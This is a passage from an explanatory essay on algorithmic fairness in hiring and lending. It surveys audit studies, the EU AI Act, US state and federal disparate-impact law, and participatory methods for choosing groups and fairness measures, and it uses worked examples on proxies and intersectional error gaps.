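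*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found something similar, though less extreme, in records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. All the applicants had played online games made by the vendor pymetrics, whose models used the results to recommend them or not. Over the whole dataset, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people and 52.5% of those from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio fell below 0.8.

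The researchers then examined each position separately, as US guidelines require. They counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Among 772 positions with enough data, 17.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants. With so many comparisons, some of these results would arise by chance, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 10.6%. About a quarter of all applications from Black people had gone to those positions.

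These findings are strong evidence that an acceptable average can hide large gaps in particular jobs. They are weaker evidence about today's tools, because the data runs from December 2018 to December 2022 and comes from one vendor that used games, not résumés. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and many lived outside the United States. The study also did not establish that any of the models was illegal, since employers might have been able to justify the disparities.

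*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found gaps that appeared only at particular stages and in particular kinds of job. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women's chances of reaching a shortlist were 0.79 times men's for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 times for full-time jobs. The study slightly overstates the case when it suggests that an audit of the kind New York requires would have declared the system non-discriminatory. Such an audit reports ratios without a verdict and would examine the stage at which the tool made its selection, though it would not have to separate jobs by salary or hours.

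New York could fix this weakness by requiring separate results for each type of job. The groups would then be smaller, so more results would be as hard to interpret as the one for 17 Native American women.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many more uses and characteristics than Local Law 144 but prescribes no calculation. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including software that places targeted job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Both the résumé tool and the software that decided who saw the advertisement would count as high-risk.

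Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the developer to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The developer must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must take account of the place and setting of that use. Because EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, the developer of the résumé tool could not reasonably ignore its older applicants. But the Act doesn't specify which age bands to compare, which measure to use or how large a gap to allow.

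Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which categories of people it is likely to affect, what harms those people might suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This comes close to requiring the stakeholder table in Microsoft's impact assessment, but the deployer must also notify a public authority of the results.

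The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers. A city council using the résumé tool would therefore have to identify the groups the tool might harm, but a supermarket would not.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin for hiring tools in August 2026, but EU institutions agreed in May to delay them, and the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. The new starting dates, which the National Law Review reported that month, are 2 December 2027 for systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products. Nobody can judge how well Articles 10 and 27 work until they apply, but EU equality law already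 covers employers that use AI.

### State laws in America

A legislature can withdraw a duty as readily as a company can, as happened in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a broad AI law that required developers and deployers to guard against algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026, before that law took effect, the governor signed a replacement. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

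The replacement statute mostly covers transparency, documentation and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply. The legislature also acted in public, after a bipartisan committee had reported, unlike a company that quietly deletes a line from its internal standard.

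By contrast, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class. Cunningham and Witt note that it also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for such classes. The Act protects people aged 40 and over, so the résumé tool's ratio of 0.52 could matter in Illinois even though it would never appear in a New York audit. But Illinois does not require an audit, so an employer there might never calculate the ratio. The state also requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, but in June 2026 it postponed the detailed rules on how to do so.

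Connecticut's law, which takes effect on 1 October 2027, focuses on disclosure. It doesn't require bias audits, but a court may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a discrimination claim. California's regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to AI and also make the presence or absence of anti-bias testing relevant to a claim. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes bills that legislators were considering in July 2026, which would add duties on testing and transparency.

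Connecticut and California give employers a reason to test but don't specify how. Their approach may work better than New York's, because an employer worried about a lawsuit has to consider every characteristic someone could sue over, including age. But an employer that tests for disparities may create evidence against itself, and one that thinks a lawsuit is unlikely may prefer not to test.

### People and harms outside the lists

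All these laws leave some people out. Federal discrimination law in the United States doesn't name low-income background as a protected characteristic, though the short hospital stays of patients from such backgrounds could mislead a system for allocating beds. It doesn't name dialect either. A claimant might argue that poor service to speakers of a dialect amounts to discrimination by race or national origin, but that argument requires the speakers to overlap closely with a group on the list. If a tool marks a person down for a three-year gap in employment, the law's protection could depend on whether that person was ill, in prison, or looking after a parent.

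Many harms also occur in situations that discrimination law does not cover. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that regulation targets specified uses such as hiring, while stereotyping can occur in everyday tasks. The biased image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" denied nobody a job or a loan, so there are no decisions from which to calculate an impact ratio. A team that treated the legal list as complete would have no reason to look at such results.

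Defenders of the legal view can reply that the law sets a minimum and companies are free to check more. This is a good reply if companies do check more, but a team short of time may treat the minimum as the whole task, much as some participants in the checklist workshops feared. The law's list would still improve on the résumé team's plan to check only sex, provided the team used all the relevant discrimination law and not just the categories in Local Law 144.

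### Fairness without priorities

A list of protected groups doesn't settle what it means to treat them fairly. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court choosing between three tools that predict whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. The first is fairly accurate overall but more often overestimates the risk posed by Black and male defendants. The second has the same error rate for every group but makes slightly more errors overall. The third matches the first's accuracy and the second's equal error rates, but needs more sensitive personal data. The usual legal lists include all these groups but don't help the court choose between the tools.

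Bambauer and Zarsky accuse regulators of "abdication". Official frameworks ask for accuracy, privacy, transparency and freedom from bias without ranking them, and regulators then criticise companies for falling short on one or another. They observe that the AI Act runs to 144 pages without setting minimum requirements or ranking its obligations. They also examine an example of discrimination from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, in which a lender quoted higher prices to a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. They ask whether this would still be racial bias if graduates of the mostly white University of Idaho got the same prices as Howard's, a question the *Blueprint* gives no way to answer.

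The criticism fits the AI Act better than Local Law 144, which names its groups and its measure but allows any result. Disparate impact law lies between them. It doesn't fix an acceptable gap in advance, but it gives the parties a sequence of questions for a judge to decide. This is slow and expensive, and a developer may not learn the answer until years after it has sold the product. Some uncertainty is hard to avoid, though, if the outcome is to depend on what each job requires.

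Bambauer and Zarsky propose that developers make their trade-offs deliberately. Where the law sets no clear priority, they would count a system with well-considered trade-offs as "fair enough". This would protect conscientious developers from being condemned for unavoidable problems. It would also return much of the choice to developers, and the teams in Madaio and colleagues' workshops often ranked groups by publicity, convenience or market size. The developer of the résumé tool could record, after careful thought, that it preferred rewarding recent qualifications to selecting older applicants at a similar rate to younger ones. An applicant of 55 could still ask a court whether the job needed recent qualifications.

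## The view that outcomes should not be compared by group

Some lawyers and officials think that no judge, company or engineer should compare outcomes by group, as applicants ask judges to do when they sue over an impact ratio. In their view, a fair employer judges each applicant as an individual, ignores race, sex and similar characteristics, and accepts the results. Most of the decisions needed to apply a fairness principle are then unnecessary, because nobody has to choose which groups to compare or how large a gap to allow between them.

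This view has been US federal policy since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order calls for judging people as individuals rather than as "components of a particular race or group", and directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, set out the legal argument for this policy in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It told the EEOC that the agency's guidelines on selecting employees were unconstitutional.

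### The case for ignoring groups

The moral argument is that discrimination is wrong because it judges people by their group, so judging results by group repeats the mistake. *Stealth Quotas*, a 2022 essay on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that most Americans favor fairness to individuals. It notes that left-leaning California and Washington had recently voted to keep bans on racial and gender preferences. Those votes are good evidence that preferences are unpopular, but a company can measure a gap between groups without giving anyone a preference.

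The legal argument starts from Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. It forbids discrimination against "any individual" "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A government lawyer who helped with the wording said that "discrimination is by its nature intentional", according to an article for the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation.

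The Supreme Court read the law differently in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black applicants more often. The Court ruled unanimously that good intentions did not excuse such requirements. In *Title VII's Classification Bar*, Morenoff (2026) objects that the Court deferred to the EEOC and cited only one provision of Title VII, in a footnote, without explanation.

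Congress amended Title VII in 1991 and set out what each side must prove in a disparate impact case. The Federalist Society article argues that the amendment regulated these claims without authorising them. That argument is hard to reconcile with the law's stated purposes, one of which is to confirm "statutory authority" for disparate impact suits. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that Congress acquiesced in the Court's reading.

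The practical argument is that comparing outcomes by group pushes employers toward quotas. Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, argues that nearly every qualification employers use has a disparate impact on some group. Almost any employer could then face a claim, and the easiest protection is to make outcomes even across groups. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others in a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that throwing them out was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

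The pressure in New Haven was real, but the city's defeat gives other employers a reason not to copy it. The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) replies to the Justice Department that an employer that hires by race to avoid one lawsuit risks another. Under the law, employers must explain a policy that screens out more of one group, but they don't have to hire more of that group. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on court cases and reasoning about incentives and gives no figures on how many employers use quotas.

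*Stealth Quotas* warns that AI could hide quotas. A developer can train a model on invented data in which every group does equally well, or penalise it for accurate results that have the wrong demographic mix. The employer that buys the model sees only the balanced results, and rejected applicants never learn why they were turned down. Such adjustments could indeed be hard to detect from outside. But the essay goes too far in claiming that only quotas can remove a disparity, because a developer can sometimes remove one by deleting an irrelevant variable.

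Unequal results can also have innocent causes. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), most of the cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon company were nonwhite and most of its other staff were white. The Supreme Court held that this difference alone did not establish discrimination, and that the proper comparison was with people qualified for the jobs in dispute. The point is sound, and the résumé tool's age gap, for instance, disappeared once the analyst counted only qualified applicants. But someone has to check whether a given gap has an innocent cause. VerBruggen (2025), writing for the conservative Manhattan Institute, finds that discrimination against Black Americans has fallen remarkably since the 1960s but that a meaningful level persists.

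Finally, critics object to the categories themselves. The Office of Legal Counsel calls "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary. An audit with a single row for Asian applicants, for example, combines people of Japanese, Pakistani and Filipino descent. That is a good reason to distrust the single figure, but it could equally justify using finer categories. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by race and sex. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said the requirement "may promote racial stereotyping at work" (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*, 2026). She was describing a risk and did not cite a measured effect. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, accused the commission of "kneecapping its ability to protect workers".

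### What the view asks of a system

A developer who accepts this view leaves protected characteristics out of the system and then checks only whether anyone was treated differently because of them. Gao and colleagues' test of language models, which used profiles that differed only in the name, is one way to check this. The developer would object to the later models that favoured Black names as much as to the 2023 model that favoured White ones.

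This view also rules out many technical remedies. Xiang (2022) observes that most techniques for reducing algorithmic bias use protected characteristics or proxies for them, while American discrimination law strongly favors decisions made without considering those characteristics. Courts might therefore allow a biased system but forbid the techniques that would correct it.

The federal government used a similar argument against Colorado's original AI law. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) asked to join xAI's lawsuit. In its complaint, which the law firm Proskauer quotes, the department argued that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes "effectively requires" developers to use race, sex and religion when they build models. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado replaced the law the following month.

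### How a proxy brings the difference back

Removing a characteristic from data does not remove its proxies. Suppose an employer has records of 200 equally qualified applicants, 100 each from groups A and B. Its prejudiced managers hired 60 people from group A but only 10 from group B. Most of group A lived in the north of the city and most of group B in the south.

| District | Hired from group A | Hired from group B | Hired in total |
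|---|---|---|---|
| North | 48 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| South | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20 of 100 |

A developer deletes the group labels and trains a tool on the remaining data. The tool learns that managers hired 50% of northern applicants and 20% of southern ones, and selects new applicants at those rates. If the next 200 applicants live in the same pattern, it selects:

Group A: (80 × 0.5) + (20 × 0.2) = 44

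Group B: (20 × 0.5) + (80 × 0.2) = 26

The impact ratio is 26 ÷ 44 = 0.59. A gap of 18 percentage points remains, down from 50, even though the tool has no record of anyone's group and treats people from the same district alike.

The remaining gap depends on how closely district matches group. Here 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, a difference of 0.6, and the new gap is 0.6² × 50 = 18 points. If the figures were 95% and 5%, the gap would be 0.9² × 50 = 40.5 points, so deleting the labels would achieve very little.

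Someone who holds the group-blind view can respond whether or not address matters to the job. If staff must reach a northern warehouse within 20 minutes of an emergency call, address is relevant, and its correlation with group does not make using it unfair. The Office of Legal Counsel would ask only whether the requirement was a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. If address is irrelevant, the fault lies with the prejudiced managers whose decisions the tool repeats. The developer should then train the tool on a better measure of performance, which involves no quota.

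Better training data would fix this tool. But the developer must first discover that the managers were prejudiced, and the simplest way to do that is to compare the rates at which they hired applicants from each group.

Supporters of disparate impact law think AI makes comparing outcomes by group more necessary. Under the previous administration, the Justice Department and other agencies warned in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that automated systems can link data to protected classes and so produce discriminatory outcomes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, argues that opaque models make it impossible to detect whether a system uses protected characteristics. "Impossible" is too strong, since a tester can change one input at a time, but that method may miss several variables that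 together indicate race. Banks et al. (2026) expect that AI will often recreate racial disparities without anyone intending it, so they want stronger disparate impact law.

### The states' reply

In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, defended disparate impact law in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office called the guidance a reminder that these protections remain in place despite federal attacks.

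The state attorneys general stress that the law forbids only unjustified impacts. They add that examining results can expose disguised, deliberate discrimination as well as unconscious prejudice. They also argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed.

Burrows, the former EEOC chair, says the doctrine led employers to reconsider arbitrary height and weight limits and unnecessary degree requirements. She also cites the EEOC's use of it in 2021 to win relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. The remedy for a bad test is to stop using it, which does not require a quota.

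Burrows calls the Justice Department's quota argument incorrect and unsupported by evidence, and points out that the law protects people of every race and sex. The Office of Legal Counsel agrees that the law must protect majority groups equally, but doesn't think this removes the pressure on employers to balance their numbers. The two sides share some practical aims. For example, Trump's order tells officials to advise employers on opening jobs to people without a college education, where appropriate.

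### The point of disagreement

Both sides condemn intentional discrimination and accept that unequal results can be evidence of it. They disagree about a practice adopted in good faith that excludes more of one group without adequate justification. The attorneys general consider such a practice unfair in itself, because people lose opportunities for no good reason. The Office of Legal Counsel treats the unequal result only as evidence that the employer probably meant to discriminate.

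In *Griggs* the Supreme Court alluded to Aesop's fable of the fox and the stork, in which the fox serves dinner in a shallow dish that the stork can't eat from with its long beak. The Office of Legal Counsel emphasises that the fox knew this and wanted the stork to go hungry. The attorneys general could reply that the stork would be just as hungry if the fox had neither known nor intended this.

The disagreement affects how much a claimant must prove. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school diplomas are related to the job. A claimant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and that an equally effective alternative, taking cost into account, would reduce it. These presumptions would have helped Duke Power, whose diploma requirement the Court rejected in *Griggs*. The Office attributes that ruling to the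 serious risk that the company had discriminated deliberately, since it had segregated jobs by race and introduced a written test on the day Title VII took effect.

The Office cites Primus (2003) to support its reading of statistics as an "evidentiary device". Primus, a law professor, had examined the same constitutional tension and concluded that disparate impact standards such as Title VII's were not unconstitutional at the time.

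Evidence can settle parts of this dispute. A study of employees can show whether address or a test score predicts performance, and an experiment with matched applicants can show whether race changes a tool's decision. Researchers could also test Lucas's fear that demographic reports encourage discrimination by comparing companies just above and just below the 100-employee threshold. But no experiment can determine whether excluding people unintentionally but without justification wrongs them, or how much proof an employer should have to provide.

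### A company under both sets of rules

The June 2026 opinion did not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). It mainly affects federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

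Suppose an Illinois employer uses the tool with the ratio of 0.59, and groups A and B are racial groups. Federal agencies are unlikely to act on that ratio alone, but a rejected applicant could sue under Title VII or under Illinois law, which forbids discriminatory effects and the use of zip codes as a proxy for race. If the employer raised group B's scores to close the gap, applicants from group A could sue for intentional discrimination. Even deleting the address might carry some risk, because the Office of Legal Counsel regards a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

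Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Employers in California have a good reason to continue, since a court there may consider the absence of testing, and those subject to New York City's audit law must test.

The safest course for an employer is probably to measure outcomes by group and examine each requirement if there is a gap. If a requirement does not predict performance, the employer should drop it for all applicants and record that reason. This would deal with the irrelevant address, but it would help less with a test that predicts performance slightly and excludes many people. A state might expect the employer to look for a less harmful alternative to the test, while federal officials might regard that search as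 racial balancing.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not cover the résumé tool's age gap. The office left out age discrimination law because the Constitution restricts distinctions by age less strictly than distinctions by race. In a broader order, Trump told the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules, including those on age. Employers still have to follow those rules unless a court or Congress overrides them.

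## The view that the people affected should choose

Developers, legislators and courts choose groups on behalf of other people. Some researchers and campaigners think the people affected should choose, because they bear the harm when a system treats them unfairly.

One argument for letting the people affected choose is that they may know things the developers don't. A 55-year-old who has sent off 80 job applications may know that online forms often leave out older qualifications, which a team of 30-year-old engineers might never think of. The other argument is that a person whom a tool can shut out of work has a claim to a say in how it ranks people, even if an expert would have made the same choice. A good survey might be enough under the first argument, but under the second, the people affected should have some power over the decision.

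Both arguments are common in official guidance. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, analysed 56 documents from 29 governments, international bodies and other organisations that recommend involving stakeholders. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted to give the people affected more power over decisions, and 26 expected developers to better understand the setting in which people would use the system.

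### Explain, ask, review, negotiate

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for people without technical training to agree on a measure of fairness. EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate.

The process starts with individual sessions, in which each person uses a program that explains eight fairness measures with plain definitions, bar charts and the individual cases behind each figure. The researcher then asks them to rank their three favourite measures, say how much unfairness they would accept, and give their reasons. Afterwards, people meet in teams to review the definitions and then negotiate a measure, or a combination of measures, that everyone can accept.

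The researchers tried this with 18 people aged 18 to 47. Their example was a model that classified loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, using a well-known German dataset of 1,000 people. They had already chosen the characteristics (age, gender and foreign worker status), so the participants decided only how to measure fairness.

Seven people's first choice was conditional statistical parity, which compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some relevant respect, *L*:

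P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *L* = *l*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *L* = *l*).

With the résumé-ranking tool, this could mean comparing older nurses with younger nurses instead of all older applicants with all younger ones. Six people chose counterfactual fairness (the same result when only the characteristic changes). Five chose consistency, under which a person's result should match those of the five most similar applicants. (Two people ranked these last two measures joint first.)

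The researchers then deliberately mixed people with different preferences in each team. The first team voted out the less popular measures and split evenly between the two most popular. It settled on conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a second check if someone complained. The second team insisted on unanimity, but nobody changed their mind, so it combined three measures. In the third team, a few people dominated the debate, and the team put counterfactual fairness first.

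Every team reached agreement without the researchers' help, but they all did so by combining measures. No one had to build a model that satisfied the combination, which could be difficult because improving a model on one measure can make it worse on another.

### An agreement from the first idea onwards

Curto and Comim (2023) propose a longer process, the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness (SAF), which begins before anyone decides to build a system.

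The development team first studies the social and legal setting, makes a preliminary assessment of the risks, and identifies everyone the system would affect, including groups especially vulnerable to discrimination. Representatives of these people then agree on fairness objectives. They can also conclude that nobody needs the system, in which case the developer should not build it.

If the project goes ahead, the team documents what people need from the system and explains why it ranks some needs above others. It recruits a diverse group of colleagues, lists the risks of bias, and invites stakeholders to take part in design sessions that draw on real experiences of exclusion. It then searches the training data for proxies and blind spots, builds the model using methods that reduce bias, tests for each risk separately, and changes the system in response to users' feedback. At launch, the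 developer publishes indicators that show whether the system meets the agreed objectives. It keeps consulting people afterwards and repeats the process when it revises the system.

Older applicants could use this process to demand a comparison by age, ask for narrower age bands, or object to automated ranking altogether. Participants in the EARN trial had much less influence because they were judging an existing model. But Curto and Comim had not tested their process in practice. It also leaves the development team to decide who the stakeholders are, so a team that thinks only about sex may invite men and women of similar ages.

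### The characteristics people choose

Two later studies used the same loan data but let participants choose the characteristics as well. The first, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), recruited 30 people with no expertise in AI, 14 of whom had applied for a loan. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher. They looked through 20 pieces of information about the applicants in the data, selected those that a fairness check should cover, and ranked them. They then matched each one with one of the eight measures or a measure they invented, and set a limit on how much unfairness they would accept. At the end they could change their rankings.

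The researchers analysed the answers of 26 participants. They excluded the other four, who did not judge the results by group and thought a fair lender should simply consider the right information, such as existing debts. This was reasonable in a study of outcomes, but it means the study cannot show how many of the people affected would want outcomes compared by group.

Experts who work with this dataset usually check three characteristics. The 26 participants chose about six each.

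| Information about the applicant | Participants who chose it (of 26) | Experts usually check it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | Yes |
| Foreign worker | 21 | Yes |
| Age | 20 | Yes |
| Telephone | 15 | No |
| Dependents | 12 | No |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 | No |

Every item except the loan amount was chosen by at least one participant. Many participants objected to any detail that seemed irrelevant to repayment, whether or not the law protected it. One called the use of telephone information "just nonsense". Others thought a lender should not judge what people wanted the money for. Nearly everyone chose both such items and protected characteristics, so they were mostly adding to the law's list, although five people left out gender.

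In the second study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people what fairness meant to them before showing them any measures. With help from a researcher and purpose-built software, the participants then turned their ideas into 47 rules that a computer could check.

Fifteen rules applied an existing measure unchanged. Only two of these concerned a legally protected characteristic, while the others covered matters such as having an unskilled job. Another eight rules combined existing measures, and six introduced new ones. The largest set, 18 rules from 12 people, dealt with the information the model used. One participant would let the model see gender and age but give them no weight, and would give credit history the most weight.

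Participants also changed how the groups were defined. Analysts of this dataset usually treat people under 25 as the age group needing protection. One participant added people over 65, whom the usual division groups with 30-year-olds.

### Equal selection rates

None of the 26 people in the first of these studies chose demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, for any characteristic. In their 128 pairings of a characteristic with a measure, they chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, their own definitions 28 times and equality of opportunity 20 times.

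This matters because New York City's audits and the four-fifths rule rely on selection rates, and demographic parity is one of the measures experts use most. An employer could publish a perfect impact ratio without telling applicants what they most want to know, such as whether their age counted against them. Curto and Comim make demographic parity a minimum requirement for any agreement between stakeholders, so their process would hold these 26 people to a standard none of them chose.

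Participants picked the measure they thought best for each characteristic, so their choices don't show that the people affected reject equal selection rates (demographic parity). A person can prefer one measure and still worry about a large gap on another. Two of the 18 people in the EARN trial ranked demographic parity third, and two participants in the study that produced 47 rules required it together with counterfactual fairness.

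How researchers explain the measures may also influence which one people choose. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) cites research in which members of the public interpreted the same measure differently depending on how it was explained to them. The setting may matter too. The loan data records who really had good credit, so participants could see who deserved a loan. Older job applicants might have less trust in a record based on past managers' ratings, and so prefer a measure that doesn't rely on those ratings.

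Participants also set strict limits, averaging between 3.2% and 6% for several of the most common pairings. Luo and colleagues report that experts often allow 10% or 20%, but these figures are not directly comparable, because the 20% comes from a ratio of 0.8 and participants were limiting a difference. If a tool selects 3% of younger applicants and 1% of older ones, the difference is two percentage points, but the impact ratio is 0.33.

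### Combining the answers

Since participants disagree, someone still has to turn their answers into one decision. Luo and colleagues suggest taking the most popular choices, negotiating, or using software to satisfy as many people as possible. These methods can give different results, as the preferences from the EARN trial show. The table follows the researchers' example in giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

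| Measure | First choices | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 36 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 21 |
| Consistency | 5 | 23 |

If a developer could use only two measures, the second would be counterfactual fairness under a count of first choices, but consistency under a count of points. Whoever picks the counting rule therefore keeps some of the power that participation was meant to give the people affected. A majority can also outvote the minority that most needs protection, and Luo and colleagues accept that popular choices may reflect society's prejudices.

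Defenders of participation can reply that experts and legislators also disagree, often in private. A developer could publish the counting rule in advance or let the participants choose it. It could also run every comparison that a substantial minority asked for, since a tool can be checked by both age and disability without anyone ranking the two.

### Who takes part

These studies would have been a poor guide for the résumé tool, whose problem is with older applicants. The oldest person in the EARN trial was 47. Of the 30 people recruited for the next study, only one was over 50, and 29 had a university degree. The researchers had sought a mix of nationalities and professions but recruited partly through university channels.

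Even a random sample of this size would often miss small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 26 people has a 59% chance of including none of its members. A developer would need about 149 people for a 95% chance of including even one, and that person could hardly speak for the rest of the group. Developers can instead look for people through disability organisations, migrants' associations and similar bodies, which works well for groups that the organisers already have in mind.

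The work also falls on people who may already have enough to cope with. Participants in the study of 26 received a £15 voucher for nearly two hours, about £8 an hour, and nine said that understanding the measures took considerable time and effort. Curto and Comim's process would ask for much more. They reply that people would consider only one specific system, with the development team's help. But an older jobseeker may apply to 50 employers that use a dozen different tools. Proper pay would help, and so would representatives, such as trade unions, who could learn the subject once and negotiate with many developers. Luo and colleagues also suggest using representatives to involve hundreds or thousands of people.

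### Knowing how a system fails

Rejected applicants don't see the ranking behind the decision, so they may misjudge what went wrong. Ten of the 47 rules kept certain information out of the model's training. Counterfactual fairness, the most popular existing measure in the study of 26, tested only the effect of the recorded characteristic. Neither approach would detect a proxy such as an applicant's address.

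Some participants noticed this kind of problem themselves. One person in the EARN trial saw that changing an applicant's age hardly affected the model's predictions, although different age groups got different results. Another objected to comparing only people with similar jobs and credit histories, because age influences both.

These insights suggest that people without technical training can criticise a measure if they have time, data and a clear explanation. The participants who wrote the 47 rules later averaged 89 out of 100 on a short test of the concepts. An expert could show participants how a proxy works and let them reconsider. In the study of 26 people, ten changed their rankings after working with the measures. A developer that sent applicants a questionnaire would get their first thoughts, and might mistake a popular remedy for an effective one.

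### Consultation inside companies

Companies may consult people without intending to change anything. Curto and Comim discuss "participation washing", in which a firm uses consultation to disguise decisions that serve its own interests. They propose that developers publish the agreed objectives, check progress regularly, and call participation effective only if the objectives are met and the participants are satisfied. This would make empty consultation easier to expose, but it gives participants no way to force a developer to act.

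Kallina and colleagues also surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. The most common ways of involving people were prototype and usability testing, which usually happen after companies have decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with its intended users or the other people it affected.

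One interviewee who had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group said managers cared only about the company's reputation, and would "do a bit" if bad press was likely to affect its numbers. The interviewee also felt pressure to get findings that suited management. This is one practitioner's account, but eight of the ten interviewees saw potential conflicts between their company's commercial interests and what stakeholders said. Kallina and colleagues recruited mainly through an online research panel, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

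The review by Deng and colleagues supports the finding about timing. Since 2023, more companies have involved users in testing and auditing, but mostly through staff such as user researchers, and after deciding on the main features. The users of a résumé tool are recruiters, so involving users might still leave out the applicants.

The three loan studies cannot show whether a company would accept what participants decided, because no lender was using the model. Luo and colleagues mention WeBuildAI, a 2019 project that used stakeholders' votes to create an algorithm for distributing donated food. That may be a favourable case, because charities have less reason to resist the result than a firm with a paying customer. A commercial developer could show that it took consultation seriously by promising in advance to run and publish any comparison that applicants requested. If the developer of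 the résumé tool had applicants' ages, an analyst could run a comparison by age in an afternoon.

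## Whether the right groups and biases can be named in advance

Comparing a system's results by age takes an afternoon, but someone has to think of age first. Although product teams, head offices, legislatures and applicants would list different groups, any list depends on its writers knowing beforehand whom a system will treat badly. Simple arithmetic shows how a sensible list can fail.

### Gaps that appear only in combination

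Suppose the developer of the résumé-ranking tool tests it on 1,000 applicants, 250 in each of four groups, and counts its mistakes.

| Error rate | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 40 or over | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| All ages | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An analyst who compares women with men finds that a tool made 50 errors among the 500 applicants in each group. Comparing younger with older applicants gives the same result. But the tool made three times as many errors with older women as with older men. That is a gap of ten percentage points between two groups of 250, nearly four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The analyst had listed both sex and age but missed the gap by checking them separately.

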